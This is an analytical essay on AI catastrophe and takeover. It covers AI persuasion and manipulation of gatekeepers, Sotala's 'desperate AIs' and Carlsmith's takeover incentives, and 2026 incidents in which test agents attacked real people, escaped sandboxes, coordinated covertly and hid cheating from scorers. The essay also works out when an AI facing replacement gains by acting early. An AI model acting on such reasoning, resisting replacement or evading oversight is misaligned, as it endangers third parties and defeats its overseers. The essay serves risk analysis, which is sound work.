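In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple software, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think the results of such attempts are partly random and that skilled people already do about as well as possible. They also discount many tests of AI persuasion because participants had little or nothing to lose by agreeing. In one test, people donated a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without an AI persuading them.

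The 2026 essay that rejects their view of AI as a normal technology calls the prediction baseless and says events are already falsifying it. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in debates. It also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one.

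The debates measured opinions, so they do not test a prediction about self-interest. The suicides and the assassination attempt are much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor meant, because the people involved did things that were terrible for themselves. But these cases do not show that an AI was more persuasive than a trained human would have been, and it is hard to know how much the chatbots contributed. With more than a billion people using AI, a few such disasters could occur even if chatbots almost never led people to harm themselves or others.

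Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment does not refute the prediction either, because giving up a £1 bonus is an even smaller sacrifice than giving up £20. Their other results weaken the reasoning behind it. If skilled people were near the limit of persuasion, champion debaters should not have lost to the AI so consistently. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that speed matters in few real tasks, yet speed seems to be much of the reason the AI won. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they made some allowance for human limits such as impatience, and that the debaters worked alone. A team of debaters sharing a keyboard and a file of prepared facts might have done better.

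### From average opinions to a willing helper

Moving opinions by 13 points on average is very different from getting an engineer to sabotage a power station. Someone who tells a stranger they have changed their mind risks nothing, whereas the engineer could lose their career or go to prison. Hackenburg and colleagues also note earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes were unrelated to its effects on behaviour, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

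However, an AI that needed a helper might not care who it was. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to do what it asked. If it approached 50,000 people, the probability of finding at least one helper would be

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99 per cent

The danger for the AI is that somebody reports it first. If p is the chance that a person agrees and r is the chance that a person reports the approach instead, the probability of getting a helper before the first report is

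p / (p + r)

If one person in 10,000 would help the AI and one in 100 would report it, the AI would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding a helper before being reported. If the request looked so ordinary that only one person in 100,000 would report it, the chance would be about 91 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that looking harmless could help an AI more than eloquence. The calculation does not apply if the AI needs one particular person, such as the only engineer with a key, because it can't move on to someone else after a refusal.

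The helper may not have to act against their own interests. Someone who mixes the contents of two vials for a generous fee, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, may reasonably think it is a good deal. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about self-interest, an AI could still get a lot of help by paying for it and lying about what the help is for. This works best for tasks that look innocent, since an officer offered money to launch a missile would know something was wrong.

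### When persuasion counts as overpowering

Strategic defeat, one of the four senses of overpowering, covers people who would have resisted an AI if they had known what it was doing. This suggests testing persuasion by asking whether the person would object on learning how the AI had changed their mind. Simon similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that scrutiny.

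A lie is the easiest case. If an AI uses a forged safety report to persuade its gatekeeper to let it out, it has defeated the gatekeeper as surely as if it had picked the lock, because the gatekeeper would almost certainly object on learning about the forgery.

Lies can persuade people about as well as the truth, at least for a while. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower average belief, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. But a later correction reversed the false belief, so an AI that relied on lies might have to act before its victims heard the truth.

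An AI can manipulate people without saying anything false, although Simon's definition leaves this out. It could mention only the facts that favoured its release, or wait until the gatekeeper was exhausted before asking. The covert chatbot was also manipulative, even if everything it said about basic income was true, because it hid that it was campaigning. Some users would presumably not mind when they found out, and others would be furious. Only the furious users would count as objecting under the test.

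An AI could cause harm by honest argument, without overpowering the gatekeeper who decides whether to release it. If the AI admits that it wants to be released, gives true and relevant reasons, and does not hide the best reasons for refusing, the gatekeeper has no complaint about the method. The decision to release it may still be a terrible mistake.

The test must use the standards the person held before the conversation, because a thorough enough manipulator could also persuade its victims to approve of manipulation, as cults sometimes do. It must also count only objections to the method, not to the result. One way to check is to ask whether the person would mind if someone used the same method to support a view they already held.

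Some cases remain unclear even with these refinements. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI typically made dozens of factual claims in about 15 minutes, far more than anyone could check while chatting. If all of these claims had been true, some participants who learned why they had changed their minds might have felt well informed, while others might have felt that the AI had simply overwhelmed them with facts.

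The test also applies only to the person the AI persuades, and other people may lose without ever talking to it. If an AI truthfully tells a general its full plans, and the general agrees to seize the capital for it, the AI has not overpowered the general. But when they use the general's tanks to seize the capital, they overpower everyone there who tries to stop them.

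## Catastrophe caused by an AI that could not win

If the general's troops take the capital, the AI that recruited the general has won. But an AI could also do terrible damage in a conflict it lost. This is the most direct reason to doubt that a dangerous AI must be able to overpower humanity.

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) notes that writers often describe what an AI could do in terms of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the power to dominate the world completely. Sotala thinks the argument doesn't need so strong a claim. He imagines an AI whose attack destroys human civilisation, as intended, but also destroys the AI. The AI never dominates the world, but hardly anyone would deny that this was a catastrophe.

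The example shows that a catastrophe does not require a decisive strategic advantage, but it does not quite show that one can happen without an AI overpowering people. If the AI wanted to destroy civilisation and did so despite everyone's resistance, it got what it wanted, even though it did not survive. A clearer case is an AI that fails to get what it wants but kills a great many people in the attempt. Suppose an AI cuts off electricity across a continent to keep its developer from replacing it. After two months, engineers track it down, delete it and install its replacement, so it loses, as the worm did in the earlier example. By then, millions of people have died for lack of clean water, heating and medicine.

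### Major strategic advantage

Sotala calls his lower threshold a "major strategic advantage". An AI has one if its technology and other strengths are enough to threaten a global catastrophe, which he defines as serious harm to people's well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths. He takes the figure from a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe, ten million deaths, is about one in 820 of the world's population. Each of the world wars killed more than that, and civilisation survived both. Near the other end of the range, the disease in RAND's study that leaves 820,000 survivors would kill more than 800 times the threshold. An AI could therefore cause the worst disaster in history while falling well short of exterminating or ruling humanity.

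Some people already have a major strategic advantage. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a blog post about the chapter, Sotala points out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. None of these leaders could conquer the world, and one who started such a war would probably be among the losers. They could start one because they have authority over weapons, which fits Patel's view of where power comes from. An AI would need similar authority or some ability that could do as much damage without it.

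### Crucial capabilities

Sotala calls an ability of this kind a crucial capability, and he focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He reasons that people worry about superintelligence because they assume it has the abilities needed to take over the world, so an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous. He concludes that crucial capabilities could appear anywhere on the path from "narrow AI" to full superintelligence.

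To be dangerous, a machine needs to excel only in the dimensions of intelligence that matter for doing harm. This answers critics who say that intelligence has too many dimensions for anyone to need to worry about a machine that is superhuman in all of them. The AI systems of 2026 can prove famous theorems but still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for office work. This unevenness is a better reason to doubt that they could take over the world than that they could cause a catastrophe. A takeover would probably require planning, persuasion and control of supply chains all at once, whereas a catastrophe might require only one very destructive skill.

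How much skill an AI needs to cause a catastrophe depends on the rest of the world. An AI with a given ability to develop biological weapons is less of a threat if countries are good at detecting and treating new diseases. One can simplify by assuming that a superintelligence would get past almost any defence, but Sotala says one cannot assume this of weaker systems. Tests of the AI alone therefore cannot show whether it has a major strategic advantage. Better defences could also remove that advantage even if the AI stayed the same.

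The chapter's title refers to the logical form "A or B or C". The usual story about AI risk is a chain in which a group builds an AI, the AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. Critics can attack any link, and Sotala agrees that such a story carries many burdensome details. If several separate routes lead to disaster, refuting one leaves the others. For example, if there were six independent routes and each had a 2 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is

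1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11 per cent

A long list of routes to catastrophe can also make the danger look bigger than it is. Anyone can add far-fetched routes, and several routes may depend on the same doubtful assumption, such as developers failing to notice a hostile system. The chapter acknowledges that someone still has to judge how plausible each scenario is.

### Why an AI might act when it expects to lose

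In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI behaves cooperatively until it is strong enough to win. Sotala argues that rivals could lead it to act sooner. Suppose two AIs could each gain a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

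The same reasoning applies to an AI that expects its developer to replace it. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of success if it acts now. If it waits two years its chance will be 50 per cent, but there is a 95 per cent chance that a model with different goals will have replaced it by then. Its overall chance if it waits is

0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5 per cent

Acting now doubles its chance of success, although it will almost certainly fail. In general, if r is the probability of replacement, an AI that cares only about succeeding does better to act now when

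chance now > (1 − r) × chance later

With chances of 5 per cent now and 50 per cent later, acting now and waiting are equally good when r is 90 per cent. If r were 80 per cent, waiting would give the AI a 10 per cent chance, so it should wait.

AI companies release new models every few months, so a high value of r is plausible. But the example also assumes that the new model has different goals. If it had the same goals, the old model could leave the takeover to its successor and would have no reason to hurry.

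Sotala suggests that an AI acting early might only want more freedom of action, or a position from which it could resist takeover attempts by stronger AIs, rather than control of the world.

Sotala combines these ideas in a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs". Many companies and governments develop AI systems, most of which do not share human values and are not yet enormously capable. Many of the systems reason that some other prototype may be stronger, so they turn against people despite knowing they will probably fail. Several have crucial capabilities and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

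In this scenario, failed attempts could be a greater danger than successful ones. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, and one failed attempt in ten kills at least ten million people. Then the chance that an attempt ends in a catastrophe without a takeover is

0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5 per cent

This is nearly twice the chance of a takeover. Humans would beat each of these AIs 19 times out of 20, so Premise 5, that humans would lose, would be false of each one.

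The invented figure of one in ten is the easiest part of the scenario to challenge. An AI with poor prospects of winning may also be too weak to kill anybody, and its developer might quickly switch it off. The scenario is catastrophic only if AI systems become able to cause great destruction before they become able to win. That is possible, as it is with nuclear weapons, but it need not be true of every dangerous technology. For example, a system that was good only at manipulating people might gain influence more easily than it could kill millions.

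### Carlsmith's framework for power-seeking

The example of the AI facing replacement compares acting now with acting later, and leaves out the option of never trying to take over. Joe Carlsmith has developed a framework that includes this option. He groups the conditions for a rational takeover attempt under three headings:

- **Agency.** The AI must be able to make plans and carry them out consistently, and must consider takeover as one of its options.
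- **Goals.** It must care about what happens in the world, and over a long enough period. An AI that only has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would last a year.
- **Incentives.** Its best plan for taking over must appeal to it more than its best peaceful plan.

The incentives depend on how much the AI would gain from success, how satisfied it would be without taking over, how strongly it objects to the necessary means, how likely it is to succeed and how bad failure would be. A simplified version is that the AI has reason to try if

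p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

Here p is the probability of success, S is the value of success to the AI minus anything it dislikes about the means, F is the value of failure, and B is the value of its best peaceful plan. If S is 100, F is 0 and B is 60, the AI needs a chance of success above 60 per cent. If F is −100 instead, it needs a chance above 80 per cent. The AI that expects to be replaced has almost nothing to gain from waiting, so its B is 2.5 and a 5 per cent chance is enough.

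Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky make it, relies heavily on the assumption that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, by many different methods. If an AI is almost certain to succeed, the risk of failure hardly matters, and it has reason to take over even if it only slightly prefers the result. If it has many methods to choose from, an objection to killing people may only lead it to choose a method that doesn't involve killing. Bostrom describes an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. This makes sense only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI.

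So refuting premise 5 weakens the case for expecting a conflict as well as the case for expecting humans to lose it. If humans would probably win, a misaligned AI that has modest ambitions and expects a tolerable future without fighting has a good reason to behave. If it could succeed only by lying, training that made it reluctant to lie might also be enough to deter it.

Sotala's desperate AIs are an exception, because they have little to lose. Developers might be able to make such AIs less desperate. If a company promised to store old models rather than delete them, and this raised the value of the AI's peaceful prospects from 2.5 to 20, a 5 per cent chance would no longer be worth taking. The promise would work only if the AI believed it and cared about being stored.

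For simplicity, Carlsmith assumes that the AI judges its chances fairly well. An AI that misjudged its position as badly as KataGo did during the ring attacks might start a hopeless rebellion without being desperate.

### Two incidents in 2026

AI systems have already attacked outsiders without any apparent plan to take over the world. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. In ten of the 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer.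 The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that it acted as it did to complete the challenge. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" (*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, 2026), presumably after the genies in stories who grant wishes in ways nobody wanted.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is weak evidence about ordinary use because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, although the model sometimes misbehaved when its instructions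 were correct.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. To test whether this explained its behaviour, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its work so far to include up to 16 hints or statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Once they had added about four, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

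Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have behaved better partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. The results suggest that a model can do harm that it correctly identifies as harm, even if it has no interest in power. AISI thinks this matters outside testing too, because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

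The second incident, also in July, was much larger. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when the models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) described them as going to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

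Ajeya Cotra helped investigate the breach with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. She had expected to find a few agents acting separately. Most of the agents were looking for information that would help them hide their cheating from the program that scored their test. They did not need to steal the answers, because the agents had already found another way to get them by cheating. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to learn something useful to the others.

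This cooperation matters for Karnofsky's argument from numbers, which depends on a large population of AIs coordinating against people. The agents at OpenAI coordinated without anyone arranging it, and some made sacrifices to do so. But they all had similar tasks, so the incident does not show that AIs working for rival companies would do the same.

Both incidents fell far short of Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths. The systems were trying to pass tests rather than avoid replacement, so they were not desperate in his sense. But the incidents show that an AI with no prospect of defeating humanity may still pursue a trivial goal by attacking people who have nothing to do with its task. To cause a catastrophe this way, an AI would need a far more destructive ability or a target on which many lives depended.

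Judging by the number of agents and their cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, Cotra sees the Hugging Face attack as more than halfway from the cheating people knew about six months earlier to a full takeover. Writing in August 2026, she expected that within six months agents would probably be able to run a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company, at a time when governments and armies depended on its systems. "More than halfway" seems too high an estimate if one also counts the later steps, which require people to keep supplying the company and trusting its systems without discovering what has happened.

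### Whether people can learn from disasters they survive

Yudkowsky and Bostrom could accept that an AI might kill millions of people without being able to win, but reply that people can learn from a disaster they survive. Investigating plane crashes, for example, has made later aircraft safer. But Bostrom thinks people will probably get only one chance with a superintelligence, because an unfriendly one would stop them from replacing it or changing its goals. On this view, whether an AI can win determines whether humanity can recover from the losses it causes.

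This is a good reason to worry most about AIs that could win. But it does not support the claim that a dangerous AI must be able to overpower humanity unless "dangerous" means capable of causing permanent loss. Even then, the claim is not exactly right, because an AI that could not win might still cause such a loss. Sotala's AI that destroys civilisation and itself would rule nobody afterwards, but any survivors might never rebuild.

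The reply also depends on people learning from the failures they survive. OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Axios reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using one of the unauthorised ways of communicating, and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about similar activity, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later admitted that some of these signs could have led it to respond earlier. The models' training may also have encouraged the behaviour, because some of them received rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment.

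Both organisations made further changes after the incidents became public. OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed one release. AISI began restricting internet access in its tests and building tools to monitor them as they ran. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider its earlier judgement about internet access as models improved. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

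Investigators can learn only from records they can trust. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Cotra and the other investigators examined, an agent had disguised what it was doing. These attempts were fairly easy to spot, but the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. Cotra fears that agents trying to fool people would leave much less evidence, and that this may be the last clear warning.

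Sotala's own answer is that a larger disaster could lead to "global turbulence", an idea he takes from a 2017 paper by Bostrom and colleagues. Turbulent events challenge existing institutions and make it harder to cooperate and plan ahead. A second AI that got out of control could then do more damage than it could in a stable world. Critch and Krueger make the same point about war, and Pizarro's conquest of an already weakened Inca empire is a historical parallel.

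A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a hostile AI would have a 1 per cent chance of permanently defeating an intact world and a 10 per cent chance of defeating a weakened one. If there is a 20 per cent chance that an earlier catastrophe has weakened the world, the AI's overall chance is

0.8 × 1 per cent + 0.2 × 10 per cent = 2.8 per cent

More than two thirds of this risk comes from the possibility of an earlier catastrophe. But if the survivors learned so much from that catastrophe that the AI had only a 0.2 per cent chance of overpowering them, its overall chance would be 0.84 per cent, slightly less than if there were no risk of an earlier catastrophe.

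Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the size of the first disaster. A break-in that kills nobody leaves companies, courts and governments able to investigate it and make new rules. A disaster that killed a hundred million people might damage those institutions, and frightened governments might rush to build their own AI weapons. The two world wars give some support to both assumptions. The turmoil that followed the First World War helped cause the Second 21 years later. After the Second, governments founded the United Nations and have so far avoided a third.

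## Loss of control without a fight

The second reason to doubt that a dangerous AI must be able to overpower humanity is that people might willingly put it in charge. They might hand over control a little at a time, for reasons that seem good each time, and then be unable to get it back. Such an AI would not have to defeat anyone, unlike Sotala's desperate AIs, which have to act against people who want to stop them.

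### Why people might release an AI or defer to it

Sotala points out that an AI's developers might set it free, or even put it in charge of a large corporation, although discussions of how to confine an AI usually assume that they want it confined. They might do so for profit. A company that makes its AI wait for human approval works more slowly than a rival that doesn't, so competition pushes even cautious companies to drop the requirement. Criminals or terrorists might release an AI to do damage, and others might release one because they think it wrong to keep an intelligent being captive. Developers might be confident that the AI is harmless because they think it too weak to do much or trust its values. A desperate person, such as someone close to death, might risk releasing an AI that could find a cure.

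In most of these cases the AI does not have to persuade anyone, so even a gatekeeper who could not be persuaded would be no protection. But some motives would give an AI more power than others. A criminal or a dying patient could release a copy of an AI, but could not give it control of a bank or an army. Competition could lead organisations to give it that control, because it affects thousands of them at once and continues to affect them after the first decision.

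An AI can also stay officially confined and still be in control. The adviser whom ministers dare not ignore resembles an example of Sotala's, in which an AI advises a corporation and has never yet been wrong. In a longer version, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI and becomes even more powerful. The AI nudges the company towards questionable actions. It also writes code, too complicated for people to follow, that sabotages other AI projects until Google dominates the world. This story begins without a fight, but Google's rivals suffer a strategic defeat, as the briber's victims do, because they would have resisted the sabotage if they had known about it.

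Sotala's "gradual takeover" is a purer case. Companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to AI systems, which improve until they are making all the decisions. People know this is risky, but they have built too much around the systems to stop easily, and the systems are profitable and good at giving people what they want. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, an earlier post by Sotala, explains why this process might reinforce itself. Once firms have automated routine tasks, the remaining work requires flexibility and makes up a growing share of the economy. Each round of automation therefore increases the incentive to build more general AI and give it more control. The post lists this as one way for AIs to gain a decisive advantage over humanity, which suggests that they could gain the power to defeat people through the handover, without having it beforehand.

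### How institutions could stop needing people

The fullest version of this argument comes from the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, who call the process "gradual disempowerment". Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, reason roughly as follows:

1. States, economies and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
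2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes the dependence on people, and this also makes their deliberate choices count for less.
4. The systems then drift towards whatever their incentives reward, such as revenue, growth or attention, even where this is bad for people.
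5. Each system affects the others, so people who have lost influence over the economy find it harder to keep their influence over the state.
6. In the end people cannot command resources or change what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

None of these steps requires an AI that seeks power or deceives anyone. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the outcome. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

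The state is the easiest case to picture. A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It also needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. If it lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI in place of officials and police, it would have much less reason to listen to anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI might give the state more influence over what citizens believe, making it harder for them to organise.

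The oil-rich monarchies of Saudi Arabia and Oman are partial evidence that a government with its own source of income can support its citizens and still give them little say. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, compares a state that depends on AI revenue with "rentier states" that depend on oil. It overstates the comparison by saying that most people in countries such as these two live in abject poverty.

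Norway also has a great deal of oil, and it is a democracy. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites it as a counterexample because the country puts its oil profits into a national fund that plausibly benefits most Norwegians. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that citizens can keep control of new wealth if they already have strong institutions when the money arrives. This fits the token-tax paper's advice to pass the tax laws before governments stop needing their citizens.

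How people could lose control of culture is less obvious. In the past, a society whose beliefs led people to stop working or having children would soon have lost out to its neighbours, which limited how far harmful ideas could spread. If machines did all the work, such a society could keep getting richer, at least by economic measures. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin he worries that as AIs pass ideas to one another, culture could evolve in ways that are bad for people.

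*Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will at first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants rather than with independent machines. If the assistants' judgements replace those of their users, but the teams still work faster than people on their own, a growing share of important work will reflect values that no one on the team holds. The human members would keep their jobs and titles, which could make the change hard to see.

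### Firms that win by ordinary commerce

Patel also describes a future without a revolt. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the normal capitalist way. Customers would switch to them because their products were better or cheaper, and firms run by people would close. Every purchase could be legal and leave the buyer better off.

This could happen slowly or all at once. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which firms can employ people, machines or both. Under some conditions, firms gradually replace people as AI improves. But if the economy has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, a small improvement in AI can suddenly wipe out the human-only ones.

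Suppose human firms can make a product for $100. Machine firms could make it for $150 this year, and their cost falls by 10 per cent a year, to $135, $121.50, $109.35 and then $98.42. If customers care only about price, the human firms keep every customer for the first four years and lose all of them in the fifth. AI improved steadily throughout, but anyone who watched only employment would have had no warning.

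Losing a job is not the same as losing control, though, and even a shrinking role for labour can leave workers richer. Pay per hour is

pay = labour's share of output × output per hour

*Resolving the automation paradox* shows that wages can rise in a competitive economy even as labour's share of income falls. If that share falls from 60 to 40 per cent while output per hour doubles from $100 to $200, for example, hourly pay rises from $60 to $80. The paper also warns that democracy may be in danger if workers own little of the capital. If firms eventually employ nobody, labour's share and wages both fall to zero, however much the economy produces. People would then depend entirely on what they owned or what the state gave them. In the pathway that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes, they have neither and cannot afford to survive.

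### Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative risks

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as in Bostrom's takeover scenario. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

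In her account of the second kind, many AI systems first cause trouble, each in its own area. The trouble spreads through connections such as those between banks and governments, and problems from different sources make each other worse. For example, automated surveillance leads citizens to resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. As the damage builds, society becomes less able to correct itself, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes it to collapse.

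She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and countries that no longer trust one another cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

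A small calculation shows how much the earlier erosion could matter. Suppose society can survive any shock smaller than R, and the chance of a larger one in a given year is e^(−R). Then

e^(−5) ≈ 0.7 per cent, and e^(−2) ≈ 13.5 per cent

If years of minor damage reduced R from 5 to 2, the yearly risk of collapse would rise about twentyfold, even though shocks had not become more common or severe. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this, investigators who looked only at the final cyberattack would miss most of the cause.

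No AI defeats humanity in either Kasirzadeh's scenario or gradual disempowerment. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with the institutions breaking down, while gradual disempowerment may end with them working extremely well, but not for people.

The weakest part of her account is the claim that society could not recover. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but most economies recovered from it within a few years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is stricter, holding that the claim that a collapse is permanent needs its own evidence, and that a society that has not recovered by a certain date may still recover later.

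### Resistance, ownership and honest advice

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that hardly anyone fights back in either account. He complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that slows the decline. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who does say that society's ability to correct itself declines, though she says little about who would try to correct it, or how. Jedlička's examples of resistance are the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and today's strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. He expects the approach of very advanced AI to cause upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

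He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government controls its economy and AI companies more tightly. Outcomes could therefore differ between countries, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of control.

The historical evidence for this objection is mixed. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in their work. But the machine-breakers lost to people who profited from the machines, after the British government sent soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička himself imagines a bloc of "AI loyalists" whose income depends on the new system. So he gives good reasons to expect a struggle, but not necessarily to expect the resisters to win.

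In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that humanity would lose its economic power. If AIs own nothing, all the income they produce goes to human owners, who can use other AIs to invest it. If AIs did earn wages, competition among cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson does expect wealth and power to become very concentrated, because most people own little capital. But he thinks that if people could align AI, the disempowerment of everyone would be about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

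Kulveit answered that owners have only the rights that a state will enforce. Someone replying on his behalf compared workers, who can earn more if they lose their savings, with pensioners, who may starve if they lose their pensions. If everyone lived on investments or benefits, one change in the law could ruin them. This is a real danger for most people, but it does not explain how those who control the state would also lose power.

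Davidson expects these leaders to have honest AI advisers who would warn them if they were about to lose control. He thinks the leaders should be able to reach an agreement, because there might be only a few dozen of them, in a handful of countries and companies. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large institutions work. In his view, presidents and chief executives often serve the organisations they supposedly run, and a government's AI would be loyal to the institution, not to any individual in it. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards.

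Much depends on whether staying in control costs something once or every year. Suppose two companies start out the same size. The first lets its AI do as it likes and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the second keeps people in charge and grows by 8 per cent. The second company's share of their combined wealth after t years is

1 / (1 + (1.10 / 1.08)^t)

The second company's share falls from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent after 50 years and 14 per cent after 100. If it instead spends one year making its AI trustworthy and then grows as fast as the first company, its share falls to about 48 per cent and stays there. Davidson's optimism fits the second case, since he thinks that millions of AI researchers could improve alignment quickly, provided the AIs were honest enough to help. If they were not, the danger would be the familiar one of AIs that seek power.

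Duvenaud is less hopeful and argues that even if everyone had an AI that was perfectly loyal to them, competition would still push them into a race to the bottom. Davidson tries to make the best case for this kind of view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies whose customers prefer systems that flatter them. People treat warnings as political attacks and gradually come to believe that AIs deserve to inherit the world. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use AIs that keep more than 99 per cent of what they produce for their own purposes. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely. He thinks AIs would have to tell the truth wherever people could check, and that this honesty might well carry over to other subjects.

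He also argues that a gradual process leaves time to respond. That is true if the damage becomes visible early, but *Organizing Intelligence* shows how steady progress can lead to a sudden loss of jobs. He allows that handing over decisions may not always be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a trustworthy AI might serve them better than they serve themselves. Someone who thinks the handover would be a disaster therefore has to explain what people would lose and why they couldn't take it back.

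### Whether people would have to lose a fight in the end

Kulveit uses the British monarchy to show that formal power can become empty. Officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, as they did in the Middle Ages, but the king now has little say in spending the money. A commenter replied that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a war against Parliament and was beheaded, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave way peacefully because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. By analogy, AIs would first take a few countries by force and the rest would then surrender, which is much closer to an ordinary takeover.

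The exchange raises a problem for the whole argument, because people who could take control back whenever they chose have not really lost it. A handover may therefore be an existential catastrophe only if attempts to reverse it would fail. In that case, catastrophe still requires the ability to overcome human opposition, but that ability comes at the end of the process. It would belong to a system of many AIs, companies and governments, with no single mind in charge.

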